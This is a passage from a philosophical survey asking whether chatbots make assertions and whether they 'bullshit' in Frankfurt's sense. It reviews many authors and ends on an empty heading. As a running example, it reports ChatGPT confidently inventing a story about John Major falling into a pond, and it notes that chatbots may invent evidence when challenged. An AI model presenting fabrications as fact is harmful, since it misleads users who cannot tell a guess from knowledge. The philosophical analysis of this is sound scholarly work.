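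The argument conflates caring about the hearer's goal with being the kind of thing that others can wrong. Caring matters for passing on knowledge because a hearer who discovers that a speaker didn't care about getting things right for her loses a reason to take his word. It is harder to see why it should matter whether anyone can hurt the speaker's feelings. Developers train chatbots to give relevant and informative answers, and a trained model might give a user's goal its proper weight without being owed anything in return. Almotahari replies that a state that imposes no obligation to reciprocate could not have the significance of discursive respect, which is the claim a defender of chatbots should dispute.

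Almotahari uses "assertion" in a technical sense, for speech whose role is to pass on knowledge directly as part of a shared inquiry. He accepts that small children assert things in the everyday sense, even if they cannot yet speak cooperatively, and by the same reasoning ChatGPT might as well. But he thinks ChatGPT's users get knowledge from it more as they would from a reliable clock or an animal's signal than by taking someone's word, which would mean it makes no assertions in the technical sense.

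His argument is compatible with chatbots having beliefs and with their output having meaning, but it leads him to doubt that language models know what their sentences mean. Borrowing an analogy from Michael Dummett, he argues that nobody understands what winning at chess is without knowing that players normally try to win. Similarly, to understand what it is for an English sentence to be true, one must know how to aim at truth when asserting things. A system that cannot regulate its statements for a hearer's benefit seems to lack this knowledge. Even if ChatGPT doesn't understand its sentences, they can still have meanings, just as a Latin oath does when the person reciting it knows no Latin.

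Almotahari also writes that classing language models as bullshitters may be too charitable. Human bullshitters at least know how truth is supposed to govern what people assert, and language models may lack even that knowledge.

### Nobody to hold to account

Theories that tie assertion to responsibility, like Peirce's and Brandom's, suggest a different objection. Butlin and Viebahn (2025) develop a version of it in *AI assertion*. They think something can make assertions only if its output has a descriptive function, meaning roughly that the output is supposed to be accurate, and if the people it deals with can sanction it when it gets things wrong.

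A language model fresh from pretraining fails the first requirement, since the job of its output is only to be a likely continuation of the text. A model that developers have adjusted to be correct, or to stick to its sources, may pass. Butlin and Viebahn argue that it still cannot be sanctioned. As Williams and Bayne report the argument, sanctioning a speaker involves three things:

- people keep track of how credible the speaker is;
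- the speaker is sensitive to the fact that they do;
- losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

Chatbots seem to meet the first condition, because users learn which ones to trust and about what. Some may meet the second, because people's ratings of their answers shape their behaviour during training. But Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think anything is bad for a chatbot. To have interests, it would probably have to be conscious, or care about something in itself or its surroundings.

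They illustrate the point with a thermometer that has a button for reporting wrong readings. After enough reports, it cleans and recalibrates itself. Its users track its accuracy and it responds to their reports, but it is implausible that it asserts anything about the temperature, or that pressing the button punishes it. A forum post, *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, presents the same view informally. Its author wants people who publicly assert something to stake some of their reputation on it.

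Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, emphasises that these responsibilities are owed to someone in particular. If you tell a friend that the bank is open on Sundays, you owe that friend a true statement and a good reason for making it. Löhr imagines a future assistant, Alexa 2.0, that announces that a film starts at 8 pm. It doesn't, the user complains, and Alexa apologises. The user is treating Alexa as having owed her a true answer, but Alexa doesn't seem capable of owing anyone anything, and nobody else seems to owe her that answer in Alexa's place. Löhr thinks that either chatbots don't really speak or people need a broader concept of responsibility that applies to machines, and he prefers to broaden the concept. The lack of accountability therefore counts against chatbot assertion only if people keep the ordinary concept of responsibility.

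The accountability objection is compatible with chatbot output having meaning, and even with a chatbot's answers having the function of being accurate. It also casts doubt on whether chatbots can perform other speech acts that bind the speaker. Promises are the clearest case, since it is hard to see what a promise would be if it created no obligation. *Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz 2025) argues that chatbots can offer only rote apologies, because apologising properly takes an agent with capacities that chatbots lack. Asking a question binds the speaker to much less, so an unaccountable system might still be able to ask one.

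These views differ in how much they deny about ChatGPT's answer about the pond. On Mallory's view, the answer was false only within a game. If ChatGPT merely lacked intentions, the answer was false, but ChatGPT wasn't telling Fisher anything. On Butlin and Viebahn's view, ChatGPT may have failed at what its answers are for, but it did not break a commitment. Almotahari's conclusion is the narrowest, because it denies only that ChatGPT gave Fisher its word as a cooperative speaker would.

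### The case that chatbots do assert

Williams and Bayne define the "Thesis of Chatbot Assertion" as the claim that chatbots built on language models can make assertions, and that at least some of their current output is assertion. They don't fully endorse the thesis, but they think its critics dismiss it too quickly.

Butlin and Viebahn concede that some models have a descriptive function, which is some reason to think that those models make assertions. People would not use chatbots as they do if the answers weren't right often enough, so being informative helps to explain why these systems continue to exist. On many theories, assertion aims at truth or presents something as true, and a system whose function is to inform seems to fit that description.

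Chatbots also appear to switch between kinds of speech. They ask questions, recommend restaurants, quote people and write stories. If Fisher had asked for a comic tale in which John Major falls in a pond, nobody would have complained that it was false. Researchers who worry about "hallucinations" mean falsehoods that a model presents as facts, which assumes that it presents only some things as facts. Assertoric force is the obvious name for the difference. But an actor's script also contains questions, warnings and statements, so the variety alone doesn't show that a chatbot's statements really have this force.

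When challenged, chatbots defend and explain their statements, mostly avoid contradicting them and often retract them when shown to be wrong. Brandom would expect much the same of someone who has asserted something, though chatbots do it imperfectly. Williams and Bayne don't think this behaviour settles whether chatbots make assertions, but they think it makes the case for chatbots much stronger than any case for a clock or a recorded message.

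Some writers assume that chatbots assert. According to *The Polite Liar* (2025), a model that prints "The meeting is at 3 PM" without access to anyone's calendar is making an assertion that claims knowledge the model doesn't have. This would break a norm of assertion, but the norm applies only if the model is asserting, which Butlin and Viebahn deny.

Cappelen and Josh Dever offer more of a defence. They suspect that existing theories of assertion are modelled too closely on human beings, and that a more abstract theory would include machines. Williams and Bayne are doubtful, because Cappelen and Dever neither supply such a theory nor show that it would be better than existing ones. Still, existing theories do have trouble with chatbots. Connolly, in *Conversations with Chatbots*, notes that chatbots can handle some implicature, which is what a speaker suggests without saying it. On Grice's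 account, implicature depends on what speaker and hearer believe about each other's beliefs, but nothing in a chatbot's design gives good reason to suppose that it has beliefs.

Williams and Bayne collect four objections to the thesis that chatbots make assertions. Two, already described, are that chatbots lack beliefs and intentions and that nobody can hold them to the rules of assertion. The third is that a system trained on text cannot understand words like "red" or "feathery". The fourth draws on Grice's theory, in which a speaker who asserts something intends her hearer to believe it, to recognise this intention, and to believe her partly because he recognises it. Anything that asserts would then need to keep track of other minds, which chatbots do unreliably at best.

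### Assertion by proxy

If the chatbot cannot assert, perhaps someone else asserts through it. Philip Nickel proposed this in 2013, comparing machine speech to that of an eight-year-old whose father sends her to the shop for flour. She says the words, but he makes the request. In the same way, the company that runs a chatbot might assert what the chatbot prints. A company is much more likely than a chatbot to meet the accountability objection, since it has interests and a reputation to lose. The proposal is compatible with the no-assertion view, because the company, not the chatbot, would be making the assertion.

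The idea that a chatbot speaks on someone else's behalf works best when an organisation has decided to take responsibility for everything its system produces, as in Mitchell Green and Jan Michel's example of a police department that issues traffic fines through an AI system. It fits general-purpose chatbots less well. Nobody at OpenAI decided to say that John Major fell in a pond, and Williams and Bayne see no clear candidate for the person or body ChatGPT was speaking for.

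Butlin and Viebahn raise a further difficulty. A proxy may be a mouthpiece, who reads out a script and asserts nothing, or a spokesperson, who has some freedom to decide what to say. ChatGPT composes its own answers, so it resembles a spokesperson more than a mouthpiece. But a spokesperson makes assertions of his own about what his employer thinks, and people can blame him if he gets it wrong. A chatbot that worked as a spokesperson would therefore need the abilities that the proposal was meant to do without.

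### Proto-assertion

Williams and Bayne begin their own proposal with a toddler who answers "zoo!" when her father asks what she did today. It is hard to say whether she has asserted that she went to the zoo, because she may only half understand the word and knows little about what her father believes or what it takes to be a reliable informant. They call her a proto-asserter, meaning that she has only some of the features of someone who asserts, or has them only to a limited degree. They compare her to a child who can take a few steps but cannot quite walk.

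Williams and Bayne argue that chatbots are proto-asserters too, with a different mix of strengths and weaknesses, and that most of the objections show only that chatbots have the relevant abilities in part. A blind person can partly grasp the word "red" from how it relates to other words, and a language model may be able to do the same. It may also have something like beliefs. Williams and Bayne cite an experiment in which Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found patterns in the internal activity of two language models that tracked whether a statement was true. When the researchers altered these patterns, the models treated false statements as true and true ones as false. The evidence for intentions is thinner, mainly internal states that represent a task, such as translating into Spanish, and that can start or interrupt the model's performance of it.

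One worry is that the thermometer with the complaints button would be a proto-asserter too, since it meets the same two conditions on sanctioning as some chatbots. Williams and Bayne reply that it lacks nearly everything else. It cannot explain or defend its readings, and it doesn't switch between stating things and joking. They expect if engineers gave it these abilities one by one, people would become less sure that it wasn't a proto-asserter.

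Green and Michel doubt that speech acts come in degrees. On their view, someone has either promised or not, and the same goes for asserting. The toddler example answers this well for understanding and belief, because children plainly acquire both gradually. It is less convincing for accountability. Williams and Bayne treat meeting two of the three conditions on sanctioning as a sign of proto-assertion, but if all three are necessary, meeting two may not amount to even partial assertion, just as a contract that needs three signatures is not partly binding with two.

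Williams and Bayne distinguish proto-assertion from quasi-testimony as Freiman and Miller use the term. For Freiman and Miller, even an airport loudspeaker or the date stamp on a photograph can provide quasi-testimony, which they seem to regard as a kind of assertion. (Mallory uses "quasi-testimony" for something that happens only within a pretence.) A proto-assertion is not an assertion, just as toddling is not yet walking. So on Williams and Bayne's account, today's chatbots, strictly speaking, assert nothing. Whether they can still bullshit depends on whether bullshitting requires the features of assertion that chatbots lack.

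## Does bullshitting require an assertion?

A chatbot that asserts nothing could still bullshit if bullshitting requires less than a full assertion or can be done with other kinds of speech. Philosophers and linguists disagree about both possibilities, and nearly all of them have human speakers in mind.

### Bullshit as a defective assertion

The linguist Jörg Meibauer makes assertion part of his definition. He takes bullshit to be an act of insincere asserting in which the speaker

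- shows only a loose concern for the truth,
- doesn't want the hearer to become aware of this, and
- expresses more certainty than such a loose concern justifies.

Meibauer takes the lack of concern and the concealment from Frankfurt, and adds the excess of certainty. ChatGPT's story about the pond seems to show that excess, since it gives the summer of 1992 as the date of a fall that nobody has any record of. But if the story wasn't an assertion, it wasn't bullshit in Meibauer's sense, however certain it sounded.

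Kotzee ties bullshit to assertion by asking which rule of assertion a bullshitter breaks. He settles on a rule against asserting what one doesn't believe, which a bullshitter breaks by having no belief either way. A rule against saying false things would miss some bullshit. Kotzee imagines applying for a job at a company he knows nothing about, after reading *Management for Dummies*, and filling the interview with remarks like "failing to plan is planning to fail". The remarks are true, as far as they go, but he is still bullshitting. A rule against saying what one doesn't know, or has no evidence for, covers too much, because naive people break it too.

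Kotzee supports this by considering what people say when they "call bullshit". Bill Clinton, defending himself against a charge of perjury, said that it depended on what the meaning of the word "is" is. Kotzee thinks a critic would naturally answer "You don't even believe that" rather than "You don't know that" or "You have no evidence for that". But this is only one example, and people fairly often say "You don't know that" to someone who is blustering.

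Actors and comedians also say things that they neither believe nor disbelieve. Kotzee excludes them on the grounds that acting and joking are arguably not assertion. Without the requirement of assertion, his account would count comedians as bullshitters. The requirement also excludes chatbots if they assert nothing.

Elsewhere in the same chapter, though, Kotzee describes bullshit as "fake assertion", which suggests that it may not be assertion at all. Unlike a broken promise, which is still a promise, a fake diamond isn't a diamond. If bullshit is more like the fake diamond, then a bullshitter only has to seem to assert something.

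Harris (2023), in *The Wrong of Bullshit*, finds roughly this kind of condition in Frankfurt. On his reading, a speaker can bullshit only if someone reasonably understands them to be asserting the truth. Anyone who accuses Stephen King of bullshitting has therefore misunderstood what a novelist does. Talk in a bull session is exempt for the same reason. The condition would also exclude the joke about the ten puns. It depends on how a reasonable hearer would take the words, so it doesn't require a bullshitter to actually assert anything.

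A chatbot might meet this condition even if it never asserts anything. ChatGPT answers factual questions in the style of an encyclopedia, so a user has some excuse for taking a reply as an assertion, even if she is wrong. But Harris presents the condition as necessary for bullshit, not sufficient. A theatregoer may also have a good excuse for mistaking an actor's lines for assertions, and the actor still isn't bullshitting him.

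### Questions and arguments

Andreas Stokke and Don Fallis define bullshit in terms of the questions that people in a conversation are trying to answer. According to Kotzee, they hold that a person bullshits if she offers an answer to a question without caring whether her evidence suggests that it is true or false. She doesn't have to assert the answer, since she can also offer it by implying it.

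Kotzee objects that a lot of talk has no clear question behind it. If two colleagues chat about the weather and the end of term, it is hard to say what question either might be dodging. This is less of a problem with chatbots, because their users often begin by typing a question. The definition fits the pond case quite well, because Fisher asked what happened and ChatGPT supplied an answer. But the definition still assumes a contributor who has evidence and could be concerned about it.

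Whitcomb (2023), in *Bullshit Questions*, argues that questions can be bullshit too, some because of what they presuppose or imply. Suppose people are discussing whether the queen stole the tarts, and someone who is only enjoying the banter asks, "How come the tarts aren't stolen after all?" He presupposes that nobody stole them and doesn't care whether this is true. Whitcomb concludes that any speech act can be bullshit, because any speech act can carry a careless presupposition or implication.

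Whitcomb is more interested in people who ask questions without caring about the answers. An attorney asks a new client whether he is innocent, but the attorney has heard so many lies that he no longer cares whether the reply is true. A bore asks what you do for a living only because it will soon be his turn to talk again. Whitcomb thinks these questions resemble bullshit assertions in important ways. The askers are insincere because they don't care about the truth, and people who habitually ask such questions may stop paying attention to how things are.

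Whitcomb also has an argument about hypocrisy. He imagines that Frankfurt's Fourth of July orator takes questions after his speech, learns the next day that none of the questioners cared whether his answers were true, and angrily berates them. Whitcomb explains the orator's hypocrisy by saying that both the orator and the questioners were bullshitting. He admits that other explanations are possible. One is that the orator tried to manipulate his audience and then complained of being manipulated, which would be hypocritical whether or not the questions were bullshit.

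Robinson, Alfano and Astola (2025) argue in *Is this a bullshit question?* that someone who asks a bullshit question doesn't care whether the answer is true, and is usually doing something other than asking, such as accusing someone, insinuating something nasty or flirting. They don't count every question with another purpose as bullshit. "Can you shut the door?" is normally a request, and the speaker wants the hearer to recognise it as one. A teacher who asks "What's 12 + 12?" knows the answer but cares what the pupil says.

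Chatbots also ask questions, and by these standards their questions don't look especially bad. The bore barely listens to the reply, whereas a chatbot's next output depends heavily on what the user has typed, though that dependence may not amount to caring about the answer.

*Argumentative Bullshit* (Gascón, 2021) extends the idea to arguments. A person who gives a reason for a claim vouches that the reason is true and that it supports the claim. When Donald Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement on climate change, he said that he represented "the citizens of Pittsburgh, not Paris". Gascón writes that even Trump knew the agreement wasn't about the citizens of Paris, so it is implausible that he meant this as a serious reason. His statement about whom he represented may have been true, but offering it as a reason to leave was bullshit.

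Gascón accepts that to assert something is to commit oneself to its truth, and he thinks that a bullshitter refuses this commitment. Together, these claims seem to imply that ordinary bullshitters don't assert anything. Gascón replies that commitment is public and depends partly on how the audience takes the words. If listeners take a remark as an assertion, the speaker is committed to its truth even if he doesn't want to be. He is a bullshitter because he won't honour that commitment. For instance, he won't answer challenges or even try to provide evidence.

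This is promising for the claim that chatbots bullshit, because users take chatbots' answers as assertions. But chatbots don't behave much like Gascón's bullshitter. His signs that a speaker may be bullshitting include refusing to give evidence when asked and showing outright disregard for opposing evidence. As Williams and Bayne noted, chatbots usually respond to challenges. They rarely refuse to give evidence, though they may invent it.

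### Promises and apologies

*Bullshit activities* (Easwaran, 2023) gives the most general account. It starts from a problem with the rough idea that bullshit is speech produced without concern for its truth. The philosopher John Austin pointed out that people often speak to do something other than state facts, such as promise, warn, apologise or get married. Someone who says "I do" at a wedding isn't trying to describe anything, so the rough definition would make every wedding vow bullshit, which would make it useless.

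Easwaran's solution is to ask what each kind of speech act is for. A speech act normally comes with a *characteristic intention*, which is the effect the speaker is trying to have, and a *sincerity attitude*, which is the state of mind that makes it sincere. He then distinguishes three ways in which a person can put forward an utterance as a promise, a warning or any other speech act:

- It is earnest if the speaker has the characteristic intention and holds the sincerity attitude.
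- It is insincere, the equivalent of a lie, if she has the characteristic intention but holds an attitude contrary to the sincerity attitude.
- Otherwise it is bullshit.

On Easwaran's account, the characteristic intention of a promise is roughly that the hearer come to expect the speaker to do something, and the sincerity attitude is an intention to do it. Suppose someone wants to discuss an idea for a paper and a friend says, "Let's meet up in the next few weeks." The promise is earnest if the friend means it and insincere if he plans to back out. On this account, neither promise is bullshit, even though promising isn't an attempt to state a truth.

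Now suppose two old college roommates who haven't spoken in years run into each other downtown, and one of them says the same words. Both know nothing will come of it. The speaker isn't trying to create an expectation, so his promise is bullshit. Easwaran also counts it as bullshit when people click to accept a software licence they haven't read. They promise to obey its terms but don't intend either to keep or to break them, because they don't know what the terms are.

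The definition also gives a sensible account of bullshit assertions. A person who asserts something normally intends her hearer to believe it by trusting her honesty, and she is sincere if she believes it herself. She can therefore bullshit either by mainly wanting something else, as the orator does, or by trying to convince people of something she has no view on. Easwaran's example is a party supporter who likes her party for its health policy and tells an undecided voter that the party will make housing cheaper, with no idea whether it will.

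Easwaran applies the concept of bullshit to actions as well as speech. On his account, it is bullshit for airport staff to make passengers take off their shoes only to give an impression of security. So is a restaurant owner's decision to install better ventilation only because the law requires it, even though his customers breathe cleaner air as a result. These cases lack the connection with truth that concerned Frankfurt. Easwaran says he isn't trying to match everyday usage. Still, the broader the concept, the less a critic says about ChatGPT's relation to the truth by applying it.

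Apologies are an important test because chatbots produce so many of them. Magnus and colleagues deny that chatbots can express remorse, take responsibility or repair trust, which is what apologies are for. The paper's subtitle, *Beyond Bullshit*, suggests that being bullshit is only part of what is wrong with these apologies.

A person who says sorry without regretting anything has still apologised, though poorly. Similarly, Austin held that someone who says "I promise" without intending to keep her word has still promised. Otherwise, people could excuse breaking a promise by saying they never meant it. If Magnus and colleagues are right, a chatbot that prints "I apologise for the confusion" hasn't apologised at all. Calling both "bullshit apologies" makes them sound more alike than they are.

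### Where the accounts disagree

The accounts differ over quite ordinary cases.

| Case | Is it an assertion? | Is it bullshit, and on whose account? |
|---|---|---|
| A joke told openly | Arguably not, according to Kotzee | No for Kotzee; yes, soft bullshit, by Hicks, Humphries and Slater's definition |
| A novel | No | No on Frankfurt's account, as Harris reads it |
| Talk in a bull session | Not a serious one, since nobody is committed to it | No for Frankfurt; Whitcomb counts a question asked there without interest in the answer as openly bullshit |
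| A question whose asker doesn't care about the answer | No | Yes for Whitcomb and for Robinson and colleagues; no by Meibauer's definition |
| An apology without regret | Not primarily | Yes for Gascón; by Easwaran's definition it is insincere if the speaker is sure she isn't sorry, and bullshit if she hasn't considered it |
| A bluffed exam answer | Yes on Kotzee's account; a different speech act for Easwaran | Yes for both |

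The joke and the novel suggest that neglect of truth isn't enough for bullshit. The question suggests that assertion isn't necessary, unless one insists on Meibauer's definition. Even Kotzee gives an example of a bullshit question, in which the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan proposed mathematical logic as a guide to how memory works. That example is hard to reconcile with the claim that bullshitting always breaks a rule of assertion.

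Answering an exam question is the case most like a chatbot's answering a user, and Kalai and colleagues compare language models to students who bluff. An examiner normally knows the answer already, so a candidate isn't writing to inform her. Easwaran therefore treats answering an exam question as a speech act of its own. It aims at the truth, because the candidate wants the marks. A candidate who has no idea is bullshitting because he has no belief either way. But in a trivia competition, everybody expects the contestants to work out a plausible guess, and Easwaran doesn't count that as bullshit.

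The same guess can therefore be bullshit in one setting and not in another. When developers test a model with questions that reward lucky guesses, the test is close to a quiz, and guessing is reasonable. Fisher was running a test of sorts when she asked about John Major and the pond. But most people who ask ChatGPT about a politician's life are not quizzing it, and they can't tell from a confident answer that it is only a guess.

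### How far the wider view helps

If people can bullshit by asking, promising and arguing, then "Chatbots assert nothing, so they can't bullshit" is a bad argument. Whether chatbots do bullshit, and whether the story about the pond was an example, still depends on what they can do if they can't assert.

If chatbots fail to assert only because nobody can hold them to account, as Butlin and Viebahn argue, they may still be able to ask bullshit questions. But this doesn't apply to the pond example, because ChatGPT answered Fisher in declarative sentences and didn't ask her anything. If the answer wasn't an assertion, a critic has to say what kind of act it was and what that kind of act is normally for.

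If ChatGPT's answer was not an assertion, it could plausibly have been a guess, the kind of reply a candidate gives in an exam, or what Williams and Bayne would call a proto-assertion. If ChatGPT has something like an intention to answer the question but no belief about whether Major fell in, its answer closely resembles that of an exam candidate who is bluffing. Easwaran's definition would classify it as bullshit whether or not it was a full assertion. Almotahari's view leaves even more room for calling it bullshit, because he denies only that chatbots assert in his technical sense, and bullshitting requires at most assertion in the everyday sense.

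The wider view is much less help against someone who thinks that chatbots have no intentions and therefore perform no speech acts of any kind. Easwaran defines bullshit as an utterance that lacks its characteristic intention, but the definition covers only utterances that someone puts forward *as* a request, a promise or an answer, and putting something forward seems to take an intention as well. Without that restriction, a chatbot with no intentions would count as bullshitting, but so would wind that makes a sound like "shhh", since it lacks the intention that goes with a request for quiet. Easwaran also accepts the common view in the philosophy of action that what makes something an act, rather than mere behaviour, is that someone does it with some intention. On that view, a system without intentions can't engage in a bullshit activity, because it doesn't engage in activities.

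Easwaran raises a related difficulty himself. On some theories, the speaker's intention is part of what makes an utterance a promise or an assertion. An utterance without the intention characteristic of a promise would then not be a promise, so it couldn't be a bullshit promise. Easwaran concedes that, depending on the details of such a theory, bullshit in his sense "might actually be impossible", even for human beings. He falls back on the claim that a bullshitter at least *pretends* to promise or to warn, and that his actual intention doesn't match the pretended one. This works for the old roommate but not for a chatbot without intentions, because there is no actual intention to compare with the one its words suggest.

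The other accounts have the same problem. The questions Whitcomb describes are bullshit because of the asker's attitude to possible answers. Robinson and colleagues say that a person who asks a bullshit question is typically performing another speech act, such as an accusation, which a chatbot can't do if it can't perform speech acts.

Gascón comes closest to doing without the speaker's intentions, because he lets the audience's response settle whether someone has made an assertion. But his account of bullshit still needs a speaker, because the bullshitter must also refuse to stand by what he has said. A critic could argue that users turn a chatbot's output into assertions by treating it as such, but that would not by itself make the output bullshit. If pebbles on a beach happened to spell "NO SWIMMING", walkers might take the words as a warning and stay out of the water. If they later learned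 that the bay was safe, they would have nobody to accuse of bullshitting them.

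## Does bullshitting require a mind that could care about truth?

Hicks, Humphries and Slater hold that ChatGPT is indifferent to truth even if it has no attitudes. If so, its indifference differs from that of the Fourth of July orator, who could have cared whether his remarks about the Founding Fathers were true. Whether this difference matters depends on what it means for a person to be indifferent to truth, and philosophers also disagree about that.

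### What human bullshitters don't care about

The philosopher Thomas Carson denies that bullshitters must be unconcerned with the truth of what they say, because some are careful to say only true things. For example, an exam candidate may fill a page with facts about a neighbouring topic, taking care to get each one right because the examiner takes off marks for errors. Carson also denies that bullshitters must intend to deceive anyone. A candidate may know that the examiner will see through his answer and write it anyway because a blank page would earn nothing.

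*What's Wrong with Bullshit* (2024) calls careful bullshit "truth-tracking" and gives further examples from CVs and the names of dishes. An applicant who describes a summer at a supermarket till as "experience in client relations" has to pay attention to the truth, since an outright falsehood could lose him the job. A defender of Frankfurt can reply that such people don't care about truth for its own sake, only about marks and jobs. But the same is true of an accountant who gets her figures right only to keep her job, and she isn't bullshitting.

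Stokke and Fallis (2025), in *Bullshitters and Ordinary Liars*, restate their earlier view that bullshitters are indifferent to where an inquiry goes, rather than to the truth of single statements. They see conversation as a joint attempt to answer questions. Briciu (2021), in *Bullshit, trust, and evidence*, quotes Fallis's version, on which an assertion is bullshit if and only if the speaker doesn't care whether the inquiry moves toward the truth, away from it or not at all. This explains how the exam candidate can be bullshitting even though he cares whether his sentences are true, since he doesn't care whether they answer the question. An ordinary liar does care where the inquiry goes, because he wants it to end in a particular false answer.

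Stokke and Fallis also explore a newer test, on which people bullshit when their reasons for saying something don't depend on whether they believe it. Louise wants to sell Tom an umbrella for his trip, so she tells him that it always rains in Chicago at that time of year, though she believes the opposite. Jerry gets out of a dinner invitation by falsely saying that he is eating with his mother. Both are lying, but on this test only Louise is also bullshitting. If she had believed her claim, she would still have made it to sell the umbrella. If Jerry had been eating with his mother, he would have said so because it was true. The contrast is delicate, and Stokke and Fallis themselves worry that Louise, had she believed her claim, might also have made it because it was true and been glad that it helped her sell the umbrella.

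The test gives a strange result for anything without beliefs. Stokke and Fallis require that the speaker make the claim for the same reason in every nearby possible situation in which she believes it and every one in which she believes it to be false. If a chatbot never believes anything, there are no such situations, so it meets this condition trivially, as does a stone. The test is informative only about things that have beliefs, or at least something that functions as beliefs.

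### Carelessness instead of indifference

Briciu's account looks the most likely of these to apply to a mindless machine, because he tries to define bullshit without mentioning the speaker's attitudes. He makes two changes to Frankfurt's account.

The first is to replace truth with evidence. He takes an example from Stokke in which Lisa, who is looking forward to a fishing trip with friends, exclaims that the fishing at the lake is outstanding, though she has no idea what it is like. She would love this to be true, so she is hardly indifferent to its truth, but she has paid no attention to whether she has any evidence for it.

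A second approach is to define bullshit by carelessness rather than indifference to the truth. For example, a mother might decide against vaccinating her child after reading around on the internet, and tell anyone who asks that vaccines cause autism. She cares about the truth and thinks she has looked into the evidence. Briciu still counts her statement as bullshit because she has been careless with the evidence. He takes from the philosopher Alan White the distinction between indifference, which is an attitude, and carelessness, which is an omission. Someone may care very much about not passing on a deadly virus and still forget to take precautions.

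In Grice's terms, a bullshitter breaks the rule against saying things without adequate evidence. Briciu insists that the subject and the setting, not the speaker's opinion, determine how much evidence is adequate. (Fallis proposed a similar account in 2009 but later changed his mind.) The story about the pond would easily fail this requirement, since nobody has produced evidence that Major fell in.

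But Briciu explains carelessness as failing to take care of something that one *ought* to take care of, so a stone that rolls into the road without taking precautions isn't careless. His account therefore requires an obligation instead of an attitude, and on Butlin and Viebahn's view, nobody can hold a chatbot to an obligation. His account also implies that the mother is bullshitting. Many would say that she is only repeating someone else's bullshit, as Webber does about people who sincerely pass on false news.

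According to Zubia Landa's *On bullshit and lies* (2025), liars must take on responsibility for what they say, while bullshitters are indifferent to it and receive a kind of tolerance that lets them evade it. The tolerance may come from the context, how they construct their remarks or their social position. People may well extend something similar to chatbots, excusing errors that they would hold against a colleague. But if a chatbot has no responsibilities, it can't evade them as a bullshitter does.

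### Not caring and having no attitude

Fisher suggests that one could resist the soft reading of the charge by insisting that bullshitting requires a positive attitude of indifference. That seems too strict even for people. Someone chattering at a party may never have considered whether his stories are true. He has no particular attitude to truth while he talks, but he can still be bullshitting. Hicks, Humphries and Slater are right that a lack of concern can be enough.

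The party case shows that people can bullshit without having an attitude of not caring about truth, but it gives no reason to think that bullshitters don't need a mind. A stone isn't called blind, because blindness is a lack of sight in a kind of creature that can normally see. "Indifferent" may work in a similar way. The man at the party lacks a concern that he could have had, and his friends can reasonably ask him to think before he speaks. A mindless chatbot lacks that concern in the way a stone lacks sight, so it may not count as indifferent.

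Frankfurt's wording can be read either way. His phrase "lack of connection to a concern with truth" could describe a machine. But he also writes, in a passage quoted in *Frankfurtian Bullshit 2.0* (Robison-Greene, 2025), that the *motive* behind the bullshitter's speech "is unconcerned with how the things about which he speaks truly are". That describes someone who wants something, so it would not fit a chatbot that has no motives.

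One reply is that a lack can be a defect in an artefact too. A fuel gauge stuck at "full" is defective because its function is to show how much fuel there is. Similarly, if a chatbot's function is to inform people, then having no connection to truth is a defect in it, though not in a stone. This gives "indifferent" a sense that doesn't require a mind. But Hicks, Humphries and Slater can't easily give this reply. They argue that ChatGPT's designers built it to produce convincing text and not to be accurate, so on their account it can work properly without any connection to truth.

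### Persons and wantons

Robison-Greene uses a different part of Frankfurt's philosophy, his theory of what a person is, to conclude that chatbots bullshit. On that theory, persons have desires about their own desires and let these higher-order desires guide what they do. For example, a woman who is avoiding sugar wants a slice of cake but also wants not to act on that desire. If she succeeds in leaving the cake alone, she exercises a capacity that is distinctive of persons. Frankfurt uses the term "wanton" for a creature that has desires but doesn't care which of them moves it, such as an animal or a very young child.

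Caring, in this theory, is more than wanting something badly. A person who cares about something stands behind her desire for it, and if the desire begins to fade, she is disposed to strengthen it again. What she cares about gives her reasons to act. Robison-Greene then argues as follows:

1. What reasons an agent has depends on what it cares about, or would care about if it were fully informed.
2. Artificial intelligence doesn't care about anything and wouldn't in any circumstances.
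3. So artificial intelligence doesn't act for reasons of this kind.

Chatbots are therefore "virtual wantons". They can't care about truth, and she infers that they are "by their very nature, bullshitters", even though much of what they produce may be true.

The inference proves too much. If very young children are wantons, they can't care about truth in Frankfurt's demanding sense either. Yet when Williams and Bayne's toddler answers "zoo!" after a day at the zoo, she isn't bullshitting her father. So an ordinary concern with getting things right must not require a desire about one's desires. Showing that chatbots can't care in Frankfurt's sense doesn't show that they lack this ordinary concern.

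Chatbots may not qualify as wantons either, because a wanton is an agent with desires and a chatbot may have none. Robison-Greene acknowledges a difference, writing that an algorithm's "impulses" are simply to do what it is programmed to do. She supports the second step of her argument by saying that AI produces its output without reflecting on whether it ought to. That description fits the ChatGPT of 2022 better than it fits a system that checks and revises a draft, though revising a draft doesn't show that a system cares about anything.

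Frankfurt's theory of persons could also support the opposite conclusion. In another passage that Robison-Greene quotes, Frankfurt says the bullshitter is "trying to get away with something". Calling someone a bullshitter is a reproach, which makes most sense if that person could have taken more trouble over the truth. Robison-Greene finds virtual wantons more frightening than human bullshitters because nobody could bring them to care. That is a good reason to be wary of them, but it also makes them different from the orator.

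*When the Wrong AI Gets Called "Bullshit"*, a post about a paper in the journal *AI and Ethics*, takes this second position. The paper argues that applying Frankfurt's concept to language models is a category error, because the concept presupposes "epistemic agency", roughly the ability to form beliefs and take a stand on what is true. The post allows an "as-if" use of the word for models that present the same practical problem as a bullshitter. One example is the question of what happened to Gaul if Rome conquered Julius Caesar. In trials reported in the post, DeepSeek often accepted the false premise and carried on, while ChatGPT tended to question it.

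### Fisher's two-step objection

Fisher wrote most of her paper before *ChatGPT is bullshit* appeared and added her reply to it during peer review. She argues that if language models have no mental states, it isn't clear that they can be indifferent to truth, because indifference may itself be a mental state. Even if a mere lack of attitudes counts as indifference, she adds, a system without mental states may not be a speaker who says things, in which case it has said nothing to be indifferent about.

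The objection that bullshitting requires a mind also applies to soft bullshit, even though this weakest charge was meant to hold whatever is true of ChatGPT's mind. The definition of soft bullshit leaves out only the most obviously mental part of Frankfurt's account, the intention to mislead people about one's agenda. It still refers to an utterance, a speaker and the speaker's indifference to truth, and each of these may require a mind.

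Fisher's objection depends, though, on language models having no mental states, or at least no intentions. If a chatbot had something like an intention to answer a question, as Williams and Bayne think possible, it might be enough of a speaker that the second step would not apply to it. It might still have no attitude to whether its answer was true. It would then resemble the man at the party, if it was also capable of having such an attitude. The argument by cases leaves out this possibility because it treats having intentions as all or nothing.

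### Mindless bullshitting

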